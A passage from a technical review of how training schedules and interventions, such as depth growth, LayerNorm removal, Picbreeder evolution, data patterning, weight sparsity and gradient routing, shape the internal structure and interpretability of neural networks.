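In the finished grown networks, the layers follow a pattern that repeats in each block. In the middle layers, attention contributes least to the residual stream in the first layer of each block and most in the last. The third layer of each block depends directly on nearly all the layers before it, as if combining their results. Skipping the second layer disrupts later computation most. Ordinary models don't show this cycle. With block sizes of three and eight, attention's contribution still peaked at the end of each block, which is strong evidence that the growth schedule caused the pattern.

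The linear network of Saxe and colleagues suggests why training doesn't erase it. Training never changes the difference between the squares of the weights in the network's two layers, so layers that start out equal stay equal, even though the loss doesn't require this. Layers with independent random weights stay different for the same reason.

Real copies do move apart, because they receive different inputs and the layers are nonlinear. But gradient descent separates them only as far as needed to reduce the error, and they have less time to separate than layers that started out different. In the finished models, the MLP weights of different blocks were still similar, whereas in the ordinary model the similarity was close to zero. The similarity was also more symmetrical around the centre in LIDAS than in MIDAS, as expected from the copying rules.

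This is one of the clearest signs of training history in a large network. It appears in models with the same loss and architecture, its period depends on the intervention, and it persists through tens of thousands of steps of identical training.

### Is a repeating network easier to interpret?

If the middle of a network repeats one procedure several times, a researcher could study a single block and reuse the explanation for the others. Some evidence suggests that the blocks do perform a repeatable step. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) ran a four-layer block in the middle of a finished model more than once before continuing to the next layer. On a task that involved copying words, this raised the grown models' accuracy by up to a factor of two, although they had never been trained that way. It rarely helped the ordinary model. Two extra passes were usually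 best, and more than two often lowered accuracy.

*Looped* transformers go further and use exactly the same weights on every pass. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained such models on chains in which each item points to the next, and found that every pass moved the computation some way along the chain, which makes it very easy to follow. However, sharing weights raises the loss of language models. A looped model with 12 distinct layers and an effective depth of 24 had a loss of 2.05, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary and LIDAS models of the same effective depth.

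Grown models avoid this drawback because their copied blocks can differ, but an explanation of a single block would miss those differences. None of these studies tested whether grown models have features that are easier to interpret or circuits that are easier to separate. A direct test would replace each middle block with the average of all the middle blocks and measure how much the loss rises. If the loss rose only a little, one description would cover most of the network.

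Growth could also weaken the common method of reading a model's intermediate layers to learn about its answer, because early-exit predictions from the grown language models' middle layers resembled the final output less. The result may be different in vision. *Growing to See* (2026) reports that growing image transformers improved the representations in their intermediate layers. The two findings are compatible, since a layer can hold useful information about an image or a text without yet containing the final answer.

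### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Another approach is to train a network in a form that learns well, then convert it into a form that is easier to analyse. An obvious target is LayerNorm, which stabilises training by rescaling the activations at each position:

LN(*x*) = *γ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and *γ* and *β* are trained weights. Dividing by *σ* makes the effect of each component depend on all the others. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the residual stream is (3, 4) and the network divides it by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If an attention head contributed (3, 0), then without it the stream would be (0, 4), and dividing by its length, 4, would give (0, 1). The head therefore raised the first output by 0.6 and lowered the second by 0.2, although it added nothing to the second component of the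 stream.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first removed this division from the smallest GPT-2. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced *σ* with a fixed average in one place at a time and fine-tuned the model between removals, because removing every division at once destroyed the model. An extra penalty kept the size of the activations similar across positions.

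The conversion took 300 to 800 training steps. On text like the fine-tuning data, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The largest converted model also failed badly on a few unusual texts.

The conversion makes one interpretability method more accurate but does not improve another. *Direct logit attribution* estimates how much each component adds to the final scores by treating *σ* as fixed, which ignores effects like the 0.2 above. For attention heads in the small GPT-2, its average error was 49 per cent of the true effect. In the converted model the error is zero, because *σ* really is fixed. But *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching, became no more accurate. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors, but they probably come from other nonlinear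 parts of the network.

The converted models also contain leftovers from their earlier design. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons", which add nearly the same amount to the score of every possible next token. This has no direct effect on the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. The neurons instead affect the probabilities by changing *σ*, which rescales everything else. In the medium-sized model, Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons before and after the conversion. Disabling them raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the converted one, so they are vestigial in Saphra's sense.

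A comparison with GPT-2 models trained without LayerNorm from the start would show how much else the converted models inherited. Baroni and colleagues had no such models, and they expect that kind of training to work only at small scale. In many heads, the first token of a text receives a large share of the attention, and in models with LayerNorm the activations at this position are also unusually large. After the conversion, these activations were of ordinary size, but 45 per cent of heads still concentrated on the first token, compared with 55 per cent before. This attention pattern may be partly left over from the original training with LayerNorm.

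### Dropping position information

For positional embeddings, researchers have compared an altered network with one trained in the final design. Most language models encode the distance between two tokens by rotating the attention heads' queries and keys through angles that depend on the tokens' positions. This speeds up learning, but the model then does badly on texts longer than those it trained on, because they involve unfamiliar angles. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps and removed the rotation at different points in training.

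| Rotation removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| From the start | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

The first three networks have the same final architecture and trained on the same number of tokens, but the one that used the rotation longest did best. It was also better than the network that never had the rotation at retrieving facts from texts twice as long as those in training. On the hardest of three versions of this task, it succeeded in 28 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the network that never had the rotation and none for the unmodified network that kept the rotation.

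A transformer without the rotation can still learn to infer positions, because each token can attend only to earlier ones, but Gelberg and colleagues proved that it learns this slowly. At the start of training, all token embeddings are small and similar, so a head without position information spreads its attention almost evenly. The gradients that would make it attend more to, for example, the previous token are also small, and they are exactly zero when the text repeats a single token. The rotation lets heads distinguish positions from the first step.

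The rotation plausibly helps the network build useful heads, which then learn to work without it. But the researchers did not track individual heads as they removed the rotation, so the network may have replaced some of them. The networks also differ in loss, and the one without rotation might catch up with more training. The experiment shows that a temporary component can speed up learning and then be discarded, but not that it permanently changes what a network learns.

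### Turning one MLP into many experts

Engineers can also convert an ordinary network into a mixture of experts partway through training. They replace each MLP with several copies of itself and add a *router*, a small set of parameters that chooses which copies process each token. If the router gives two copies weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their combined output equals the original MLP's output, so the conversion need not change what the network computes.

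The copies begin to differ only when the router sends them different tokens or weights them differently. The router's early choices are largely arbitrary because the copies start out identical. As in a depth-grown network, one would expect the experts to stay more similar to each other than experts that began with independent random weights, which could make them harder to tell apart by function. To test this, one could compare converted networks with networks of equal loss that had separate experts from the start, and measure how similar the experts are and how much damage removing each one does.

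### Changing the objective after pretraining

Before releasing a language model, developers nearly always fine-tune it on example conversations, which is called *instruction tuning*. They often also apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The architecture usually stays the same while the objective changes.

A short calculation suggests that reinforcement learning builds on behaviour the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), where *w* is a single weight. When a developer supplies the right answer as an example, the loss is −log *p*, and its gradient has size 1 − *p*. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer maximises *p*, and the gradient is *p*(1 − *p*). If the model already gives the right answer half the time,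 the two gradients are 0.5 and 0.25. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, they are 0.999 and about 0.001. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens behaviour that the pretrained model already shows occasionally, but has great difficulty creating behaviour that the model never shows. This argument applies only to behaviour, and the features the model uses to produce that behaviour could still change.

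Old structure can survive later training, as it did when Bruijns and colleagues taught small transformers to refuse a task. Baroni and colleagues gave their control models ordinary fine-tuning and kept LayerNorm, and these models had the same top three confidence neurons as the original GPT-2. But disabling those neurons had less effect than before, so a component can survive further training and still become less important.

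The effects of growth also lasted through a late change of data. Kapl and colleagues repeated the last 30,000 steps of training with far more mathematics in the training data. On the reasoning primitives, the ordinary model rose from 34.6 to 39.2 per cent and the model grown with LIDAS from 48.0 to 52.6. Both gained 4.6 points, so the grown model kept its lead but did not learn more from the new data. It learned faster in a separate fine-tuning test on variable assignment in computer code, where it was above chance with 64 examples while the ordinary model was close to chance even with 128.

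Comparing features before and after fine-tuning is easier in one respect than comparing separate training runs. Both models descend from the same weights, so a given neuron or direction often keeps its meaning, and researchers can compare it directly across the two. They can also train a crosscoder on both models and look for features whose decoder vector is close to zero in one of them. But fine-tuning changes both the training text and the objective. A feature that appears during instruction tuning might have appeared just as readily if the model had continued ordinary pretraining on the same conversations. Training a second copy of the original model that way would separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of the new data.

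## Networks found by open-ended search compared with networks trained on a fixed target

Nearly all the experiments so far used gradient descent to set the weights. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with a search in which people bred networks over many generations with no final target. They found that two networks can draw the same picture with very different internal computations, and they think this is largely because of the path each search took.

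### Networks that draw one picture

Each network in the study draws a single image, one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's coordinates *x* and *y*, its distance from the centre and a constant. Its three outputs give the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The units use a mix of activation functions, including a bell-shaped one. A bell-shaped function of *x* has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so anything the network computes from it alone has left-right symmetry.

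These networks are unusually easy to inspect. The image shows the network's output for every input, and researchers can draw a similar picture for any hidden neuron by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there.

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images, each generated by a neural network. It displayed 15 images at a time, and the visitor picked one or more. The site then randomly altered the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes combining them, to produce the next 15. Visitors could change goals along the way. For example, if an egg began to look like a teapot, the visitor could start selecting for teapots. They could also publish an image for others to continue from. The site used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

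### The same skull from gradient descent

One line of breeding produced a network that draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw the same image. They tried gradient descent on a network with the evolved network's irregular wiring, but all three attempts failed. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, with extra units that copy values from layer to layer. They gave this architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels of the image. The trained network's skull looked the same as the original. They repeated the procedure with a butterfly and an apple.

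In pictures of the evolved skull network's hidden neurons, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of these pictures are distinct. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches of fine detail, and the two sides don't seem to match until the output layer.

The researchers also used *weight sweeps*, in which they gradually changed one weight, kept the others fixed and redrew the image. One weight in the evolved skull network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem. In the trained skull network, every weight they swept distorted the image in a meaningless way. The published examples show both networks at their best, but the researchers also released the full set of sweeps.

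The trained network's features might be orderly along directions that don't line up with single neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues drew the principal components of each layer. These looked slightly tidier, but still nothing like the evolved network's neurons. Sweeping several weights together in random directions showed the same contrast between the two networks as sweeping single weights. Ordinary ReLU networks trained on the three images were disorganised too.

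### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each regularity and separate mechanisms for independent properties. The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that training towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce the first kind.

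The function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a V, illustrates fracture. One network computes |*x*| and multiplies it by a weight *k*. Another multiplies the right arm of the V by *k*₁ and the left arm by *k*₂. If all three weights are 1, both networks compute the same function. Changing *k* to ½ makes both arms less steep, while changing *k*₁ to ½ affects only the right arm and breaks the symmetry. If the weight that controls the slope also changed the colour of the line, the network would be entangled.

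Factored representations resemble the separable circuits that some curricula produce, but by definition the network must also reuse one mechanism wherever the same regularity occurs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a case where two representations match on observed data but differ under intervention. The skull networks fit this description well, because they produce identical pixels and their outputs differ only when someone changes their weights.

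### Is the path responsible?

Left-right symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any of them looked like a skull. Later changes built on neurons that were already symmetric. The network trained by gradient descent had the skull as its target from the start and, according to Kumar and colleagues, learned the two sides separately. Once both sides are correct, there is no remaining error for training to reduce by merging them, much as in the two-cue network. The researchers suspect that something similar happens in language models. A model that encounters arithmetic and calculus at the same time may develop separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus.

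Picbreeder and gradient descent differ in more than the order of discoveries. Picbreeder used random mutation instead of gradients, relied on human choices and grew its networks gradually. The architectures also match less closely than they seem to, because many connections in the layered version of the evolved network are zero, while gradient descent can use them all.

Human choice makes the weight sweeps especially hard to interpret. Visitors chose among randomly mutated networks, so a network whose image became incoherent when its weights changed would have had few attractive descendants. Over many generations, this favours networks that respond to weight changes in an orderly way, which is what a weight sweep tests. The network trained by gradient descent was under no such pressure, so a fairer comparison would also train it to keep its image coherent when its weights change randomly.

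The study also covers only three images, with one evolved network for each, so it can't measure how much evolved networks vary across random seeds. People selected the images and may have preferred those that such networks can represent neatly.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the sequence of goals by training a network of fixed size by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, one after another, and then on the skull. A second version could test gradual growth by adding neurons whenever the ancestors gained them. Neither the original study nor its main follow-ups report such a run.

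The closest control is a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley. They ran NEAT without human choices, using finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the open-ended search matters more than NEAT. The result suggests that mutation and growth aren't enough, but size is only an indirect sign of fracture. Removing the people also removed the intermediate images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of human choice from that of the sequence of goals. Earle and colleagues have since rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents making the choices, to see whether the agents could match the original's creative output. Weight sweeps on those networks could show whether human taste is necessary.

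### Keeping the evolved wiring

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) tested the role of the architecture. Do, Shah and colleagues kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and trained it with Adam. With suitable settings, the hidden features became partly organised, and many were symmetric, but training never reached the evolved solution. The wiring therefore seems to explain part of the difference, although the evolutionary search also produced that wiring.

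Gradient descent can also produce more orderly features without the evolved wiring. Do and colleagues trained a dense network, looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical pictures, and removed one of each pair. They then retrained the smaller network and repeated the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods, including the lottery ticket procedure, did not have this effect on networks pruned to the same size.

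A test of this difference changes each non-zero weight slightly and checks whether an image-recognition model still classifies the image as, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Removing similar neurons always gave a score above 0, while the other pruning methods scored 0 on all three Picbreeder images. The test is cruder than looking at the sweeps, since a weight that has no effect on the image also passes. Scores also peaked at a particular depth for each image, so a comparison using only one architecture could be misleading.

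Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that nearly all low-loss solutions should be well factored at the ideal width and depth, but in their own table the share is about 0.3 per cent for a task with three component parts.

### A penalty for irregular features

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, used gradient descent with an additional penalty. (Two of the four researchers, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original study.) A second network tries to compress each neuron's picture into two numbers and rebuild it. The main network then minimises

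total loss = image error + *λ* × rebuilding error

Regular pictures are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. The second network learns only from the quarter of each picture that it already rebuilds best. If it also learned from the rest, it might adapt to the irregular parts instead of pushing the main network to change them.

In successful runs on the butterfly, the hidden neurons were visibly more regular and more often symmetric. This weakens the case that an open-ended path is necessary, and the researchers present the penalty as a possible alternative. But the results varied with the seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Many neurons were also near-copies of each other, so the representation was not clearly unified.

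The penalty stayed on until the end of training, so these networks had a different final objective. Researchers could test whether a temporary penalty has a lasting effect by removing it and continuing training on the image error alone.

Sheppard and colleagues also applied the method to grokking, on division modulo 97. One version, which penalised irregular attention patterns, cut the median time to reach 99 per cent test accuracy from 98,000 steps to 13,000. When the second network was random and never learned, the median still fell to 33,000. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from restricting the activations to a few dimensions, whether or not the second network has learned what regular patterns look like.

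### Do factored networks forget less?

A factored representation should also make later learning less disruptive. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* by repeatedly training networks towards a changed image and back. They trained on only part of the picture and measured the damage to the rest. In one task, the skull's mouth opened and closed over 30 cycles. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventionally trained network's face gradually deteriorated. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot.

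Most of the targets came from weight sweeps of the evolved networks, which could have given those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model make two new targets, a skull with a smaller nose and one with a differently opened mouth. Over 120 cycles, the evolved network again forgot less, but its advantage took longer to appear when measured by pixel error because its image shifted early. Some other targets made this way worked less well.

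Networks that were not evolved can also learn representations that reduce forgetting. Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to treat pixels as similar where the evolved networks did, which reduced forgetting in three of four tasks. Rewarding left-right symmetry during the initial training on the butterfly reduced forgetting by an average of 47 per cent over 20 seeds, while rewarding top-bottom symmetry increased forgetting.

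They also built networks by hand for |*x*| and trained them on positive inputs to change the slope from 1 to ¼ and back. These networks forgot some of the left side of the function if the target changed in one jump, but very little if it changed in at least five small steps. Small steps didn't help conventionally trained networks. A gradual sequence of goals can therefore preserve a factored representation, but in this experiment it didn't create one. The result is only indirect evidence about Picbreeder, where the sequence began before the network had learned anything.

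### Fracture in language models

Most evidence of fracture in larger models comes from their answers. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace numbers at chosen positions in a list, but not words at chosen positions in a sentence. These failures could occur because the models use separate mechanisms for the same operation, or because a single mechanism received poor input, such as inaccurate information about word positions.

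Evidence about newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a study in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning reduced GPT-5's performance at following instructions by 18.3 per cent. But they also cite findings that language models represent days of the week, colours and counts along regular curves in activation space. They think better measures of fracture are needed. One option is activation patching, which could test whether a model uses the same components to add pencils as to add geese.

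How fracture relates to interpretability is also unclear. Kumar and colleagues thought polysemantic neurons were probably a consequence of fracture, but Sheppard and colleagues warn that a representation can be hard to interpret without being bad.

### Could scale or grokking repair it?

Kumar and colleagues think more data might help. A network trained to draw many skulls might eventually replace its separate mechanisms with one for symmetry, and they suggest that such a change could underlie some cases of grokking. They think GPT-4 may have unified its methods of adding in this way. But it may have learned enough separate shortcuts to cover all the usual questions, and we can't tell from its answers alone which of these happened.

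They doubt that grokking is a reliable remedy, since it requires suitable weight decay and enough data, and nobody knows how often it occurs when a model learns many skills at once. Even if it were reliable, they argue, learning in a better order might make the cleanup unnecessary. They are most concerned about new areas of knowledge, where examples will always be scarce.

The single-skull experiment cannot test these ideas, because the network trained on every pixel and no unseen pixels were left to test generalisation. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two skulls, then four, eight and far more. Do and colleagues trained one network on three images, and its clearly separated features disappeared. Three images are too few to rule out a different result at larger scale, and a fair test would use many images that share the same symmetry.

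## Designing schedules to make networks interpretable

Most methods for training interpretable networks, like the penalty of Sheppard and colleagues, stay in place until the end of training. They change the data, the connections or the updates, and any benefit may come from how the change unfolds over time or simply from the conditions at the end. A permanent constraint usually makes a network less capable. Lifting it before training ends might avoid this, as in the imbalanced curricula of Bruijns and colleagues, which ended on an ordinary mixture of data.

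### Working backwards from structure to data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose the structure they want a network to have and calculate which training data should produce it. Interpretability researchers usually try to work out a network's structure after it has been trained.

They describe the structure with a list of numbers, *μ*, one for each component, such as an attention head. A head's number is the average rise in loss when they randomly perturb that head's weights, as in the head-by-head estimates of the LLC.

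A *susceptibility* is the rate at which such a number changes when the training data shift slightly towards one example:

*χ* = (1/*nβ*) × ∂⟨*φ*⟩/∂*h*, at *h* = 0

Here *φ* is the rise in loss caused by disturbing the component, ⟨ ⟩ is the average over disturbances, *h* is the extra share given to the example, and *nβ* sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards low loss. Nobody has to retrain the network to measure this, because the derivative can be calculated from a covariance over the same disturbances:

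*χ* = −Cov(*φ*, *ℓ* − *L*)

where *ℓ* is the loss on the example and *L* the average loss. If the disturbances with a high *φ* tend to be those that suit the example, giving the example more weight makes them more likely, and the average *φ* rises.

With one row for each component and one column for each example, the susceptibilities form a matrix *χ*. A small change d*h* in the data then changes the structure by d*μ* = *χ* d*h*. Wang and Murfet reverse this equation to find the data change for a desired structural change:

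d*h* = *χ*⁺ d*μ*

The matrix *χ*⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of *χ*. Among all the data changes that reach the target, it gives the smallest.

### An example with two heads

Suppose the training data contain three equally common kinds of text, and two attention heads have these susceptibilities:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Head B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each row adds up to zero because susceptibilities average to zero over the original data. An engineer wants to raise head A's number by 0.1 without changing head B's. Adding 0.05 to text 1's weight and subtracting 0.05 from text 3's would raise A's number by 0.1, but it would also raise B's by 0.05.

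The rows are independent here, so *χ*⁺ = *χ*ᵀ(*χχ*ᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix *χχ*ᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and multiplying its inverse by the target (0.1, 0) gives (0.067, −0.033). The data change is therefore 0.067 times A's row minus 0.033 times B's row, or (0.067, −0.033, −0.033). Head A gains 0.067 from text 1 and 0.033 from the reduction in text 3. The reductions in texts 2 and 3 have opposite effects on head B and cancel.

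The same calculation for lowering A by 0.1 and raising B by 0.1 gives (−0.1, 0.1, 0), which is 0.1 times the difference between the two rows. The third entry is zero because text 3 affects both heads equally. When two rows have the same sum of squares, the best way to move the two components in opposite directions is to favour the examples on which their susceptibilities differ most.

### Speeding up or preventing induction heads

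Wang and Murfet first tried this on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. It has 16 attention heads, so every token in its context has 16 susceptibilities. Their second principal component roughly contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model, and tokens that continue a repeated sequence lie at one end of it. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each factor.

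With a factor of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and became stronger. Ordinary models had one induction head or sometimes two, while models trained with a factor of 4 often had three. The intervention was not perfectly selective, since a factor of 0 also changed how the heads responded to word endings and numbers.

Anyone who knows what induction heads do could have guessed that removing repeated sequences would prevent the heads from forming. Comparing these models with ones in which every repeated sequence gets the new weight, without using susceptibilities, would show how much the susceptibility calculation adds.

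### Choosing between two bracket rules

In the second experiment, networks had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as in "(()())". The training data left out all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

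Singular learning theory predicts that, of two solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and they had high susceptibilities in networks that check nesting. "Almost equal" strings also have two more brackets of one kind than the other, but their closing brackets tend to appear earlier than their opening ones. These strings had high susceptibilities in networks that count brackets. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence about which rule is right.

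The researchers generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks in the second row learned to count, but the shift in the third row is smaller. The 100 networks are also not fully independent, because they came from ten seeds with ten data orders each. The "almost equal" strings were predicted to raise the LLC of the counting solution. They instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, but lowered the nesting solution's more, so the gap still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suspect that the added data were too large a change for an equation that describes only tiny changes.

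In both experiments the researchers changed the data once, before training, and kept the change throughout. Adjusting the data during training, as structure forms, is still a proposal. The results therefore show that the choice of data can select a circuit, but they don't show whether a schedule can. The theory behind the method suggests that a schedule shouldn't matter, because a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. An easy test would be to train the bracket networks with extra "almost nested" strings, then return to the original data and see whether they still count. The two-cue network suggests that they would, since counting already fits the original data and leaves almost no error to correct.

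### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to simplify a network is to remove most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if it grows quickly enough.

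The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss low when every other unit was held at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

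Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its loss and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues struggled to scale past tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. To partly work around this limit, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark.

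*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

### Does it matter how the network becomes sparse?

Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks by lowering the share of non-zero weights steadily from 100 per cent to the target over the first half of training, then holding it there. In their largest and sparsest models, spreading the reduction over 80 per cent of training worked better. The gradual reduction helped only if the learning rate also rose, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of non-zero weights remaining. Keeping one weight in 100, for example, multiplies the rate by ten.

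Because of a programming error, the embeddings, output weights and biases became sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, rather than gradually like the rest of the network. Correcting the error made the models very slightly worse in both loss and circuit size, so the researchers kept it. Sparsity therefore does not need to be introduced gradually in every part of the network, although a difference that small might be due to chance.

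These comparisons come closer than most to isolating the schedule, because networks that reach the same sparsity by the halfway point then train under the same constraint. However, training on more tokens generally made the circuits larger, even as it lowered the loss, so a fair comparison must match both the amount of training and the final sparsity.

### Making attention sparse afterwards

A model can also be made sparse after pretraining, just as LayerNorm can be removed then. In a transformer, every position can draw a little information from every earlier one, which makes it hard to trace where an answer came from. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of positions in each head a gate that is open or shut. The gate is open with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the match between query and key. A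 match of 0 opens the gate half the time, and a match of −5 less than 1 per cent of the time. A shut gate passes on nothing, whereas ordinary attention weights can be tiny but never exactly zero.

Fine-tuning then minimises

expected number of open gates + *λ*(loss − *τ*)

where *τ* is the highest acceptable loss. The factor *λ* adjusts itself. It rises when the loss is above *τ*, so that training concentrates on prediction, and falls when the loss is below *τ*, so that training closes more gates. The network thus becomes sparse only as fast as its performance allows.

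| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Gates still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 to explain 90 per cent of its preference for the right answer on a copying task, and 9 in the sparse version. On other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions. The fall in connections is partly automatic, since the fine-tuning turns off more than 99 per cent of them. The fall in heads is better evidence, because the penalty doesn't depend on the number of heads.

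Making attention sparse takes much less compute than making weights sparse, but it leaves the MLPs as dense as before. Draye and colleagues leave open whether training with sparse attention from the start would produce different or simpler circuits. Comparing their models with those of Gao and colleagues can't settle this, because the two groups made different parts of different models sparse.

### Penalising long connections

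In a drawing of a trained network, the parts that work together are usually scattered among the rest. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in a plane and penalised long connections:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* Σ *d* |*w*|

where *w* is a connection's weight and *d* its length. A connection with weight 0.5 and length 4 costs 2, but only 0.5 if its two neurons are a distance of 1 apart. Gradient descent can shrink a weight but can't move a neuron. Every 200 steps, the researchers therefore also swapped neurons within a layer wherever this lowered the cost, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

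When one output depended only on two of the four inputs and the other only on the remaining two, the network split into two visibly separate modules. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. The error on two of three mathematical formulas became roughly 8 and 11 times as large, but stayed small.

Modules that look separate do not always work independently. A network trained this way on modular addition had three modules, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting. The result also fits the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which adds together scores from several frequencies, and in which the right answer may score highest only when all of them are included.

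The penalty for the formulas followed a schedule: weak for 5,000 steps, ten times stronger for 10,000, and weak again for 5,000. Training ended with the weak penalty, so some of the order in the finished network may be a lasting effect of the strong one. The strong penalty may have driven some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights close to zero, from which they would recover only slowly, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. Training for 20,000 steps with the weak penalty alone would show whether the strong phase was needed.

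### Deciding where a capability is learned

For some purposes it is enough to know where a capability sits, without knowing how it works. Developers could then remove it or watch for its use. In *gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced, the engineer decides which training examples may change which parts of the network. The network computes its output as usual, but each activation *a* passes through

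*m* *a* + (1 − *m*) stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but lets no gradient through. The result always equals *a*. If the mask *m* is 1, the example can train the weights behind this activation, and if *m* is 0, it can't do so through this activation.

One experiment trained an autoencoder to compress images of digits into 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16, with an added penalty on the size of all the numbers. A new decoder, then trained on the last 16 numbers alone, redrew the digits 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blur for every 0 to 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs. This separation would not have arisen by itself, since an encoding trained on only one group of digits also captures the other group well.

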